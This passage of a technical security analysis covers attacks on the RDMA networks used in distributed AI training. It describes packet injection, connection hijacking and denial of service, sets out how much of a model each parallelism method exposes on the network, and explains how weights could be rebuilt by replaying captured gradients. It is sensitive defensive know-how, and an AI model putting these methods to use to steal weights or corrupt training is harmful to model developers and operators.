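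Unauthorized memory access is also a greater danger in shared storage systems than in training jobs. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) considers RDMA's reliance on memory keys suitable for trusted clusters but risky in public clouds. A storage server accepts connections from many customers, so one customer can connect legitimately and then try another's keys. The ranks of a training job are meant to connect only to each other, so it is harder for an outsider to get a connection from which to try keys. An outsider who can reach PyTorch's unprotected set-up services can get in more easily through those.

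### Forging packets from the same server

Attackers in ReDMArk needed administrative rights to inject packets. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an ordinary user can also inject them if they share a server and its network card with the victim. The study concerns storage systems accessed through RDMA, but the injection also works on other RDMA connections.

The attack combines two weaknesses. None of the network cards tested prevented two connections on the same machine from having the same remote destination, and an RDMA packet contains the number of its destination connection but not that of the connection it came from. If an attacker creates a connection with the same destination as the victim's, the receiving card can't distinguish their packets. The operating system doesn't intervene because RDMA bypasses it, and the attack works even on connections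 that the operating system created.

The attacker still has to know the victim's connection number and sequence number. Taranov and colleagues examined 31 cards of five models from Mellanox and Broadcom, and all five assigned connection numbers in order from a fixed starting point. On a 25-gigabit Mellanox card, their program could try every sequence number in 1.6 seconds, about eight times as fast as ReDMArk's program.

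This attack is better suited to damaging data than to stealing it. A forged write needs no reply, but the reply to a forged read request would presumably go to the victim's connection, so the attacker wouldn't receive the requested piece of the model. Acknowledgements never reached the false connections either, so the researchers could send only 128 packets from each before it stalled.

IPsec did not stop the attack. The researchers set up an encrypted channel between two Mellanox cards and could still inject packets as an ordinary user, without the keys. An IPsec policy applies to all traffic between two network addresses, so two users who share a card also share the encrypted channel. The card encrypts the forged packet and gives it a valid authentication tag, just as it does for the victim's packets, so the receiver can verify which machine sent the packet but not which user.

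IPsec protects against injection from other machines because an attacker there can't produce a valid tag. Without IPsec, a remote attacker with administrative rights can give their own network port the victim's address. On the researchers' InfiniBand cluster, an administrator of a single machine could change its address on every attempt. Many engineers had thought this was impossible on InfiniBand, where a central program called the subnet manager assigns the addresses, a task NVIDIA lists in its InfiniBand security guidelines. The subnet manager corrected the change, but sometimes only after several seconds, which left enough time to inject packets.

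Large training jobs are less exposed to attacks from the same server than shared storage systems are, because they normally occupy whole servers and don't share network cards with strangers. The researchers also assumed that the operator had not divided the card into separate virtual cards for different users. The risk is higher for a small job on a shared server, or for a large job whose servers also run less trusted software, such as a monitoring program, under another user account.

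### Slowing down and breaking connections

RDMA networks are also vulnerable to denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a service without reading or changing its data. One such attack uses forged congestion notices. When a switch is overloaded, it marks the packets passing through, and the receiver then sends a short notice that tells the sender to slow down. Taranov and colleagues found that these notices are unprotected and that an attacker needs only the victim's connection number to forge one. When they sent 10 million forged notices in 20 seconds, the victim's connection slowed from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04.

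IPsec would block such notices from an outsider, but it didn't prevent another of their attacks, in which an ordinary user forges a request to disconnect. The request goes to the RDMA connection manager, a standard component that many programs use to open and close connections. The manager accepts messages from any sender who supplies the right connection keys, which are easy to predict and travel unencrypted. The card doesn't close the connection itself, but the applications act on the request and close it. Programs such as NCCL, which exchange connection details over TCP instead of using the connection manager, should not be open to this attack.

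An attacker can also cause damage without forging anything, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *LoRDMA* (2024) using short bursts of ordinary traffic. RoCE networks usually avoid losing packets by having a full switch signal the upstream device to pause. If several machines send a burst to the same switch port, the pauses spread back to other switches, whose queues fill with unrelated traffic. The senders of that traffic then receive notices to slow down. They slow down within microseconds but recover slowly, so a short burst has a long effect, even on connections that share no link with it.

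Wang and colleagues tested this on a real cloud cluster using NCCL Tests, a set of benchmarks for all-reduce and other collective operations. Performance fell by 18 to 56 per cent. In simulations, the attackers needed only about 2 per cent of the machines in the network to affect nearly all connections. Of these experiments, this is the closest to an attack on a training job. Encrypting the job's traffic would not have helped, because the attackers sent valid packets between their own machines.

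Sharing a network card makes disruption easier still. In ReDMArk's tests, one or two machines that flooded a card with requests cut other users' reading speed to between an eighth and a tenth of normal. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) found a similar problem in a newer card, NVIDIA's BlueField-3. They divided the card into virtual cards and assigned them to separate containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. When one container opened many connections and sent small requests through them, its neighbour's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second. In the worst case, the neighbour's delay rose by a factor of 1,117. The virtual cards kept the containers' data apart but shared the same memory caches and processing circuits.

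### Checking packets in switches and network cards

Network switches can stop forged packets without encryption. Bedrock, by Xing and colleagues, uses programmable switches, whose operators can write small programs that inspect and change packets at full speed. It gives every switch port an identifier and records which network address belongs behind which port. An attacker can change the address in a packet but not the port their cable is plugged into, so the switch drops any packet that arrives through the wrong port for its address.

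Attackers on the victim's own server use the same port as the victim, so Bedrock needs another method for them. A small program in the operating system records which process created each connection. Ordinary RDMA packets don't include the number of the connection they came from, so the program puts it in place of the destination number in outgoing packets. The switch then uses it to look up and restore the correct destination. NeVerMore's injection attack depends on a user being able to send packets to someone else's connection, which this method prevents.

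Bedrock's switches can also check which memory a connection may use, and can log RDMA requests so that operators can later look for data theft. These access rules fill a gap, since none of the 13 publicly available RDMA systems that Xing and colleagues studied used memory windows to tie a key to one connection.

Bedrock doesn't encrypt anything, and its design assumes that the switches and servers are trustworthy. Someone with a tap or a compromised switch can still read every gradient. Bedrock mainly protects a network against its own users, so a cloud provider might want encryption as well.

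*JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the checks from the switch to the network card. The paper criticizes Bedrock for ignoring the messages that set up and close connections, and for sending traffic between two programs on one server out to the switch and back. The JANUS system runs on BlueField-3 cards, which have their own processors. It inspected all RDMA packets at the card's full speed of 200 gigabits per second, and 99 per cent of packets arrived within 4.33 microseconds. It relies on trusted switches, as Bedrock does, and also on trusted network cards.

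That assumption about the cards can fail too. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026), NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in BlueField-3 in July 2026, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. It lets an attacker write data to unintended places in memory and possibly run code. The flaw is in a component that emulates ordinary network cards and is unrelated to RDMA's packet format. But an attacker who takes over a card that encrypts traffic may be able to read the data before it is encrypted.

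### Whether current hardware still has these flaws

Some of the weaknesses come from the RoCE and InfiniBand packet formats, so new hardware that uses the same formats has them too. For example, packets have no field for the sender's connection number. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes the built-in checks as insufficient to prevent hijacking, and *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still lists built-in encryption as missing.

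Manufacturers can fix other weaknesses by changing firmware or drivers. For example, a card could assign connection numbers at random or refuse to open a second connection to the same destination. Taranov and colleagues suggest refusing second connections as a simple fix, though it could make connections slower to open and help an attacker discover whom other users are connected to. They prefer adding four bytes to each packet for the sender's connection number, but that would require changing the standard.

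There is little evidence on whether manufacturers have made such fixes. Chen and colleagues still list connection hijacking and unauthorized memory access among the serious threats to RDMA clouds, but they cite the studies from 2021 and 2022 for this. Kim and colleagues experimented on a current card but deliberately excluded protocol flaws. It is therefore unclear whether a card sold in 2026 still has predictable connection numbers. Operators can check their own hardware by opening a series of connections and looking at the numbers.

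Attackers don't always need to see or forge packets. *Pythia* describes how one machine can work out which parts of a server's memory another has used by timing its own RDMA requests, which return faster for data the server's network card has recently handled. The method reveals when someone used a piece of data but not what it contains, so it wouldn't give an attacker the weights. Encrypting packets doesn't prevent this attack.

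### What forged traffic would do to a training job

The researchers carried out these attacks on storage systems, test connections and benchmarks, so the effects of forged packets on a training job have to be inferred from how collective operations work.

In the example with four ranks, the running total for position a was 1 after rank 0, 11 after rank 1, 111 after rank 2 and 1111 after rank 3. Suppose an attacker who controls a switch changes the 11 to 511 on its way to rank 2. Rank 2 adds its 100 and sends on 611, rank 3 adds 1000, and the all-gather phase distributes 1611 to every rank. Nothing in the process reveals the error, because no rank has the others' numbers. After dividing by four, all the ranks use a gradient of 402.75 instead of the correct 277.75.

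In general, if an attacker adds $\delta$ to a partial sum among $N$ ranks, the simple update rule changes the weight by an additional

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\delta}{N}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing by $N$ offers little protection, because the attacker can choose a larger $\delta$. With an optimizer that keeps running statistics of past gradients, the false value also affects later steps.

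If the attacker instead changes the finished sum 1111 in the all-gather phase, on the last link it travels, from rank 1 to rank 2, only rank 2 receives the wrong number. Its copy of the model then differs from the others, and in plain data parallelism no later exchange of weights corrects this. An operator can detect the difference by periodically comparing checksums of the ranks' weights. This check wouldn't detect a false number in the reduce-scatter phase, because every rank would have the same wrong weights.

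A bystander who injects packets has much less control than someone with a compromised switch. The bystander would have to write to the right buffer after the real data arrives but before the rank uses it, and the ranks reuse their buffers constantly. Most forged writes would probably come too early or too late to have any effect, and a successful one would replace part of a gradient that the attacker had never seen.

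Large errors are easy to notice. A huge gradient value can make the loss jump, and training software can limit the size of gradients or skip a step that contains invalid numbers. The developers can then return to an earlier checkpoint, losing the work done since. Small errors are harder to detect but do less damage. *SENTINEL* (2026) analyses this for training among participants who don't trust each other. In that setting, an attacker alters activations, and the participants average the resulting gradients over $d$ copies of each part of the model. One altered copy contributes only $1/d$ of the average, and its influence is limited if a detection system rejects large deviations.

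An attacker might prefer to give the model a particular flaw, such as a wrong answer to certain questions. This is difficult without knowing the weights. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) examines attackers who can add fixed amounts to gradients but can't see the model or its data, in a system where several parties compute on encrypted data. It finds neural networks especially hard to target, because very different sets of weights can represent the same function. For example, if two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections, the network's answers stay the same, but a change meant for one neuron now affects the other. This limit applies mainly to attackers who can change the traffic but can't read it.

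Making a model generally worse requires less knowledge. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes how malicious code inside the training program can tamper with gradients so that training looks normal but the resulting model is worse. An attacker with access to the training code is in a much stronger position than one with access only to the network.

Stopping a job is easier than corrupting it in a useful way. In a ring all-reduce, each rank needs a piece from its neighbour before it can send the next one, so one slow connection soon holds up all the others. In the earlier example with eight GPUs, each GPU sends 448 megabytes per all-reduce. At the 2,713 megabytes per second that Taranov and colleagues measured before their attack, this takes about 0.17 seconds. At 0.04 megabytes per second it would take more than three hours, and the software would probably time out long before then. If a connection fails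 completely, the job usually has to restart from its last checkpoint. Hardware faults cause similar interruptions in large clusters, so an operator might replace cables and network cards before suspecting an attack.

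## What each way of splitting a training job sends over the network

How much of a model crosses the network depends on how its developers split the training job, and large jobs usually combine several methods.

The example here is a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Its developers train it on nodes that each have eight GPUs and eight 400-gigabit network cards. The traffic volumes for this model are calculated from array sizes, not measured.

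### Plain data parallelism and optimizer sharding

In plain data parallelism, the weights cross the network only at the start, when rank 0 usually broadcasts them to the other ranks so that all copies of the model begin identical. In a new training run, these weights are random and have no value by themselves, but they would help someone reconstruct the model from its gradients. The broadcast is more sensitive when developers fine-tune a finished model or restart an interrupted run, because it can then contain trained weights.

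After that, each step sends only gradients. In a ring, data enters a node through a network card, passes through the eight GPUs over NVLink and leaves through a network card. The node therefore sends as much over the network as a single rank in a ring does, which is about twice the size of the gradient when the ring is large. For a 140 GB gradient, that is about 280 GB per step. If NCCL spreads the work evenly over eight cards, each card sends 35 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds at line rate.

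Training software often stores gradients at four bytes per entry. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives about 810 GB for the weights of Llama-405B and about 1,620 GB for its gradients. If the ranks also send gradients at four bytes per entry, the traffic doubles.

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every rank stores the same optimizer state. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced sharded training under that name, counts 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer state. A model with 7.5 billion weights then needs 120 GB on every GPU. ZeRO first applies optimizer sharding: each rank stores the optimizer state for its own part of the weights and updates only that part. With 64 ranks, the requirement falls to 31.4 GB, or to 16.6 GB if each rank also keeps only its part of the gradient.

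With optimizer sharding, a reduce-scatter first gives each rank the finished gradient for its part of the model. The rank updates those weights, and an all-gather then sends the new weights to all ranks. An all-reduce consists of the same two phases, so the total stays at 280 GB per node, but half of it is now updated weights. Someone tapping the network would capture the weights after every step without having to reconstruct them. Developers choose optimizer sharding to save memory and may not think of it as a security decision.

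### Full sharding

In full sharding, each rank permanently stores only its own part of the weights as well. PyTorch calls its version fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the ranks all-gather a layer's weights just before computing with it and delete them afterwards. In the backward pass, they usually gather the same weights again, and then reduce-scatter the gradients. The network delivers the next layer's weights while the GPUs compute the current layer.

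Each of the three exchanges moves about 140 GB per node, for a total of 420 GB per step. That is 52.5 GB per card, which takes just over a second at line rate. A single gather takes 0.35 seconds and contains the whole model. The weights may cross the network more than twice per step. A rank that processes its batch in four portions normally gathers the weights twice per portion, or eight times per step.

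PyTorch lets developers skip the second gather by keeping the weights in memory between the forward and backward passes. They can also split a temporary copy of the weights across the GPUs of one node, so that the second gather stays on NVLink. Both options reduce network traffic, but an eavesdropper can still capture the weights from the first gather.

*ZeRO++* (2023) reduces the traffic between nodes to a quarter. The ranks send the weights at half their size in the forward pass, use a copy of the weights inside the node in the backward pass, and send the gradients at a quarter of their size. An eavesdropper would get eight-bit weights instead of sixteen-bit ones, which is a small loss because many companies run their finished models at eight bits anyway.

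A compromised node in a fully sharded job receives the complete weights in every step simply by taking part. It doesn't normally hold the whole model at once, but malicious code could save each layer before the training software deletes it.

### Hybrid sharding

Full sharding becomes slow in large clusters. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch system for training language models, explains that the delay of each gather grows linearly with the number of devices until it exceeds the computation time. Hybrid sharding therefore divides the ranks into groups, which *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes as a grid of $R$ groups with $S$ ranks each. Each group splits one complete copy of the model across its ranks and gathers weights only within the group. Ranks that hold the same part of the model in different groups then all-reduce their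 gradients.

If each group is a single node, the weights stay on NVLink and only gradients cross the scale-out network. In the 70-billion-weight example, each GPU holds an eighth of the gradient, or 17.5 GB. It sends about 35 GB to all-reduce that share with its counterparts in other nodes, the same amount each network card sends in plain data parallelism.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses this division on clusters of Ascend accelerators grouped into "supernodes" with fast internal links. Ranks gather weights and reduce-scatter gradients within a supernode, then combine the results into larger all-reduces between supernodes, because the slower network handles fewer, larger messages more efficiently. The design is meant to speed up training, and it keeps the weights off the slower network as a side effect.

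Memory limits how far this can go. At ZeRO's 16 bytes per weight, the example model needs 1,120 GB, or 140 GB on each of a node's eight GPUs. That fits on a 192 GB GPU if the activations don't take too much space, but not on an 80 GB one. By the same calculation, a rack with 72 GPUs of 192 GB on one scale-up network could hold at most about 860 billion weights, before counting activations. Developers of larger models have to save memory in other ways or send weights between racks.

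### What one tap sees

In a single ring of $N$ ranks, each link carries $(N-1)/N$ of the finished gradient sums, as in the four-rank example. When the ranks gather weights, each link carries the same fraction of the weights, which is all but the piece the next rank already holds. With a thousand ranks, a tap on one link would capture 139.86 of the 140 GB in one gather.

Real clusters spread each node's traffic across several cards. With eight cards per node, each carries about an eighth of the traffic, or 17.5 GB per gather. It is probably the same eighth every time, because NCCL assigns each parallel channel its own region of the array. If so, recording one cable for longer would not capture the rest, and an eighth of the numbers in each layer isn't enough for a working model. An attacker would have to tap all eight of a node's cables to get everything. The traffic into a node lacks different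 pieces from the traffic out of it, so recording both directions would fill the gaps.

An attacker who takes over a switch doesn't necessarily see more of the model than one who taps a single card's link. In the layout where each of a node's cards connects to a different switch, cards with the same number in every node share a switch. If the rings also connect cards with the same number, which is the efficient choice in this layout, each switch carries the same eighth of the model from every node.

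The fractions also depend on the algorithm. *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020) describes a reduce-scatter in two stages, first along the rows of a grid of devices and then along its columns. The second stage works only on the pieces left by the first, so in a grid with 16 devices per row, a link in a column would carry at most a sixteenth of the array.

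### Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism

Developers can also divide the model's computation instead of the training text, so that the weights stay where they are and the activations travel.

In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of every weight matrix. They compute partial results for the same text, then combine them with an all-reduce. ZeRO counts six all-reduces per layer in each step: two in the forward pass, two in the backward pass, and two more when the GPUs recompute activations discarded to save memory. If the example model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers, one array of activations for a 4,096-token text is 67 MB, and each GPU sends about 64 GB over all the all-reduces. For ten such texts, each GPU would send more than four times the size of the model's weights, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up network.

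Pipeline parallelism sends much less. It assigns consecutive layers to different groups of GPUs, called stages. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that only one set of activations per token has to pass between stages. In the example, that is 16 kilobytes per token, or 67 MB for the whole text, and the same amount returns as gradients in the backward pass. This lower volume suits the scale-out network. A compromised node receives activations from the neighbouring stages and has only its own stage's weights in memory.

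Adding pipeline parallelism to data parallelism also reduces what a tap can capture, because ranks exchange gradients or weights only with other ranks in the same stage. With eight stages that each fill whole nodes, each of a node's eight cards carries a sixty-fourth of the model, or about 2.2 GB.

Context parallelism divides a long text among GPUs, which then exchange activations when tokens in one part need information from another.

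Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate sub-networks, or experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. With the experts on different GPUs, the token's activations have to travel to the chosen ones, and the results have to come back. According to NVIDIA, each GPU sends approximately

$$T \cdot K \cdot h \cdot \frac{E_P-1}{E_P}$$

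numbers on the way out, and as many on the way back. Here $T$ is the number of tokens on the GPU, $K$ the number of experts per token, $h$ the number of activations per token and $E_P$ the number of GPUs that share the experts. With 4,096 tokens, eight experts per token, 7,168 activations and 64 GPUs, that is about 462 MB in each direction for every mixture-of-experts layer. When the experts span several nodes, this traffic leaves NVLink for a network with a fifth to a tenth of the bandwidth. NVIDIA found that it can take up to 60 per cent of training time without optimization.

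Expert parallelism can keep most of a model's weights off the network. GPUs need to add up an expert's gradients only if several of them hold copies of that expert. In an NVIDIA example with 256 GPUs, each expert exists only once. All the tokens for an expert go to one place, so the gradient computed there is complete, and neither it nor the updated weights have to cross the network. Most weights in such models can belong to experts. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Larger jobs tend to keep several copies of each expert, and the gradients for those copies do cross the network.

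These methods are exceptions to AWS's general statement that distributed training transmits weights and not the training dataset. They send activations computed from the training text, though not the text itself.

### Sending weights to inference servers

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, adds a transfer made solely to deliver the model. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers generate the answers on separate inference servers and must send those servers the new weights after every step or every few steps.

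*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system in which the trainers send about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step. The trainers gather the weights layer by layer, convert them to the layout that the inference software loads, and send them to 24 GPUs through a communicator set up by rank 0. Sending the data takes about 0.7 seconds per receiving node, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds, mostly because of the gathering, conversion and loading.

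When a single trainer sends the whole model, its node is an attractive target because all the weights pass through it. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual design and criticizes it because one network card limits the speed. In the paper's system, each training GPU writes its share of the weights directly into the inference GPUs' memory. The system sent a trillion-weight model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds, after converting it to eight bits. If the load is even, a tap on one training GPU's connection would capture about 4 GB, or 0.4 per cent of the model. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports a similar speed, about two seconds for several terabytes.

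In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), every inference replica receives the full weights. An attacker who takes over one replica's servers therefore has the model, even if the transfer was spread out.

Direct writes also create an opportunity for forgery, because the inference software in Licker and colleagues' system doesn't take part in individual transfers. A forged write would change the model's weights, not just one gradient, but only until the next update overwrote the change.

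Developers want these transfers to be fast. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes systems in which all the trainers and inference servers wait until the slowest server has installed the new weights. Developers can save time by sending only the weights that changed. Inference servers use weights rounded to two bytes, and most updates are too small to change the rounded value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) used this to shrink the transfers more than a hundredfold in a test over the public internet. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) shrank them by a factor of 32 to 54, or about 100 with compression, without changing any bits of the result.

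An eavesdropper who had the starting model and recorded every update could keep an exact copy up to date. Without the previous version of the model, the changed weights alone are of little use. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that is already trained, and SparseRL-Sync's test used one that anyone can download. Smaller transfers also take less computation to encrypt, which makes it harder to justify sending them unencrypted.

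### Checkpoints and attention caches

A checkpoint contains all the weights and usually the optimizer state. Each node typically writes its own part to shared storage, often over a separate network. Checkpoints are easier to encrypt than gradients because nodes write them much less often. A processor core that encrypts 10 GB per second would take two seconds to encrypt 20 GB, a delay that hardly matters if it occurs only once every few hours.

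Attention caches (the KV caches that vLLM also sends between servers) cross the network when a finished model answers users. Some operators process the prompt on one group of machines and generate the answer on another, so the first group sends the cache to the second. In Licker and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-235B, a prompt of 4,096 tokens produced 256 pages of 32 KB per layer, or about 8 MB. The cache contains no weights, but Inavolu and Hasan use it as their main example of unencrypted RDMA traffic and warn that a passive tap, a rogue switch or another customer on the same network could read it.

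### Exposure by method

The last column lists what arrives over the network. A compromised node can also read whatever weights it already has in memory.

| Method | On the scale-up network | On the scale-out network | Do weights appear directly? | What one compromised node in the job receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Gradients | Gradients, and the starting weights once | Only at the start or after a restart | The full gradient sum in every step |
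| Optimizer sharding | Gradients and updated weights | Gradients and updated weights | Yes, in every step | The full updated model in every step |
| Full sharding | Weights and gradients | Weights and gradients | Yes, usually twice per step | The full model, layer by layer |
| Hybrid sharding, one node or rack per group | Weights and gradients | Gradients | Only on the scale-up network | The gradient sums for its part of the model, and any weights from the rest of its group |
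| Tensor parallelism | Activations | Usually nothing | No | Activations for its share of the text |
| Pipeline parallelism | Sometimes activations | Activations and their gradients | No | Activations from neighbouring stages |
| Expert parallelism | Token activations | Token activations, if experts span several nodes | No | Activations of the tokens sent to its experts |
| Weight transfer in reinforcement learning | Weights, while trainers gather them | Weights | Yes, at every update | Up to the full model |
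| Checkpoint writes | Usually nothing | Weights and optimizer state, often on a separate storage network | Yes | Nothing when saving; its part of the model when loading |
| Attention-cache transfer | Sometimes cache entries | Cache entries | No | The caches of the requests it handles |

### Two published training runs

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the cluster on which Upstage trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights, in the second half of 2025. The job used 60 nodes, each with eight B200 GPUs and eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand ports. With FSDP, throughput fell by 22 per cent when the engineers went from 16 to 60 nodes, and they used hybrid sharding to recover it.

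Solar Open's training run used hybrid sharding but still sent weights over the scale-out network, because each of its six groups spanned ten nodes and the GPUs in a group had to gather weights from each other over InfiniBand. At two bytes per weight, gathering all the weights once would bring about 200 GB into each node, or 25 GB through each port. The real figure may be lower, since the run used a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A group probably couldn't have fit on one node, because the model needs 1,632 GB at 16 bytes per weight and a node has 1,536 GB of GPU memory.

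Lablup also mentions tensor parallelism within each node, but the listed configuration contains only hybrid sharding. The batch size supports the listed configuration, because the stated total of 13,440 texts is exactly 28 for each of the 480 GPUs, so each GPU was working on its own texts.

Checkpoints travelled over a physically separate 200-gigabit RoCE network. For most of the run, each node wrote about 20 GB every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Each checkpoint from the 60 nodes therefore totalled about 1.2 TB, or about 12 bytes per weight, which is consistent with a four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte optimizer statistics. A tap on one node's storage cable would capture a sixtieth of each checkpoint.

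Loading a checkpoint exposes more data on each cable than saving one. Every group of ten nodes needs the complete state, so each node reads about a tenth of it, or 120 GB. This is consistent with the roughly 200 GB per node that Lablup recorded at start-up, which included training data. Lablup counted 224 multi-node training sessions in 73 days, about three a day, so this traffic was not rare. The storage system was an even better target than the cables. Its contents grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. At 1.2 TB per checkpoint, that would be around 400 copies of the model.

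*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different combination for another mixture-of-experts model: eight pipeline stages, groups of eight GPUs that share the experts, and data parallelism with optimizer sharding. The ranks therefore exchange updated weights in every step, but only with ranks in the same stage. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 stages for the model's predecessor. Newer GPUs with more memory allowed the developers to halve that number, which reduced the time GPUs spent waiting for each other. Having fewer stages also doubled the share of the model in each stage, and therefore the share that someone could take by compromising a single node.

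## Whether model weights can be rebuilt from captured gradients

An attacker who captures a full set of weights can run the model straight away. Full sharding sends the weights themselves across the network, so there is nothing to reconstruct. Plain data parallelism sends almost only gradients, each of which contains just the numbers the ranks use to compute a single step's change to the weights. An attacker would have to work out the weights from a long recording of these gradients.

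### Adding up the changes

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), a paper on recovering training data, uses the simple update rule for ordinary distributed training. After $T$ steps of that rule at a constant learning rate $\eta$, the weights are

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

where $w_0$ stands for the starting weights and $g_t$ for the averaged gradient in step $t$. An attacker who knows the starting weights, the learning rate and every gradient can compute the final weights by addition, without the training text and without running the model. This is a replay of the training run.

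When an attacker replays recorded gradients, an error in the copied weights neither grows nor gets corrected by later gradients. The recorded gradients stay the same whatever weights the attacker has, because the ranks computed them for the real weights and not for the attacker's copy. During training, a slight change to a weight also changes the next gradient, so two almost identical runs can drift far apart.

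In an invented example of the effect, a single weight starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradients in four steps are 2, 1, −0.5 and 0.5. The right-hand columns add weight decay, which shrinks the weight by a fixed percentage, here 10 per cent, in every step.

| | Final weight without decay | Error | Final weight with decay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training, or a complete replay | 0.200 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
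| Replay that starts from 0 instead of 0.5 | −0.300 | −0.500 | −0.232 | −0.328 |
| Replay without the second gradient | 0.300 | +0.100 | 0.177 | +0.081 |

The error in the starting weight stays the same size without decay, but falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of its original size with decay. The error from the missing gradient shrinks less because only two steps follow it.

### Replaying AdamW

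Developers of language models commonly use an optimizer called AdamW. It keeps two statistics for each weight, a running average of the gradient ($m$) and a running average of its square ($v$):

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$w_t = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\, w_{t-1} - \eta_t\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how quickly the influence of old gradients on the averages fades, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The learning rate $\eta_t$ normally changes during training.

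Both averages depend only on the gradients, so an attacker with a complete recording can compute them. That would also give the attacker the optimizer state, which is useful for training the stolen model further.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, apply the AdamW rule repeatedly to express the final weights in terms of the starting weights and all the updates. If $u_t$ stands for the fraction in the equation above, the result is

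$$w_T = P_0\, w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t\, \eta_t\, u_t \qquad P_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_i \lambda)$$

The factor $P_t$ is the share of the update from step $t$ that remains at the end of training. Bordt and colleagues studied how quickly models forget training examples, but the equation also describes what is needed for a replay.

| What a replay needs | Effect of not having it |
|---|---|
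| The starting weights | Every weight is off by a fixed amount, which shrinks only through decay |
| Every finished gradient sum | Each missing sum leaves an error that later steps don't correct |
| The learning rate in every step | The updates are too large or too small |
| The values of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ | The updates differ slightly, or old ones fade at the wrong speed |
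| The limit for gradient clipping | Steps with unusually large gradients count too much |
| The order of the parameters | The attacker can't tell which number belongs to which weight |

Developers often publish some of these settings, and others have customary values. *Straight to Zero* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) both give 0.1 as the typical decay in language-model training. The published information can be incomplete, and Bordt and colleagues had to assume this value for Llama 3 405B. An attacker could also try several plausible settings on the same recording and keep the one that produces the best model, so keeping the settings secret offers only weak protection.

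Gradient clipping limits the effect of unusual batches. If the gradient's length $\lVert g \rVert$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit $c$, the software multiplies the whole gradient by $c/\lVert g \rVert$. This normally happens after the all-reduce, so the captured gradient is unclipped. An attacker can calculate the length from the complete gradient but has to estimate it from only an eighth. AdamW makes errors in this estimate less serious. If every gradient is too large by the same factor, the factor appears in both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ and almost cancels out, so only variation in the factor from step to step matters.

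A mistake in the order of the parameters is more damaging. The gradient crosses the network as a long series of unlabeled numbers, and assigning one layer's numbers to another makes both layers useless. But PyTorch groups gradients by a fixed rule, so anyone with the developers' exact code and model design would have much of the information needed to work out the order.

### When the starting weights are unknown

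Each step multiplies an error in the starting weights by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, this factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps,

$$0.99997^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

so about 5 per cent of the error remains. Most developers lower the learning rate during training, which also weakens the decay. The table shows how much of the error remains in each case.

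| Steps | Constant learning rate of 0.0003 | Learning rate falling evenly from 0.0003 to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | 86% |
| 50,000 | 22% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

The effect of a 5 per cent error depends on the size of the weights. If the final weights are about as large as the random starting weights and the attacker starts the replay from zero, the result differs from the real model by about 5 per cent of a typical weight. For comparison, companies sometimes round the weights of finished models to four bits, which allows 16 values, and many models still work well. If these values are evenly spaced over six standard deviations, the typical rounding error is about 12 per cent of a standard deviation. A replay with a 5 per cent error would therefore probably produce a usable model, while a 22 per cent error might do serious damage. An attacker with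 some computing power could also repair part of the damage by training the copy a little further.

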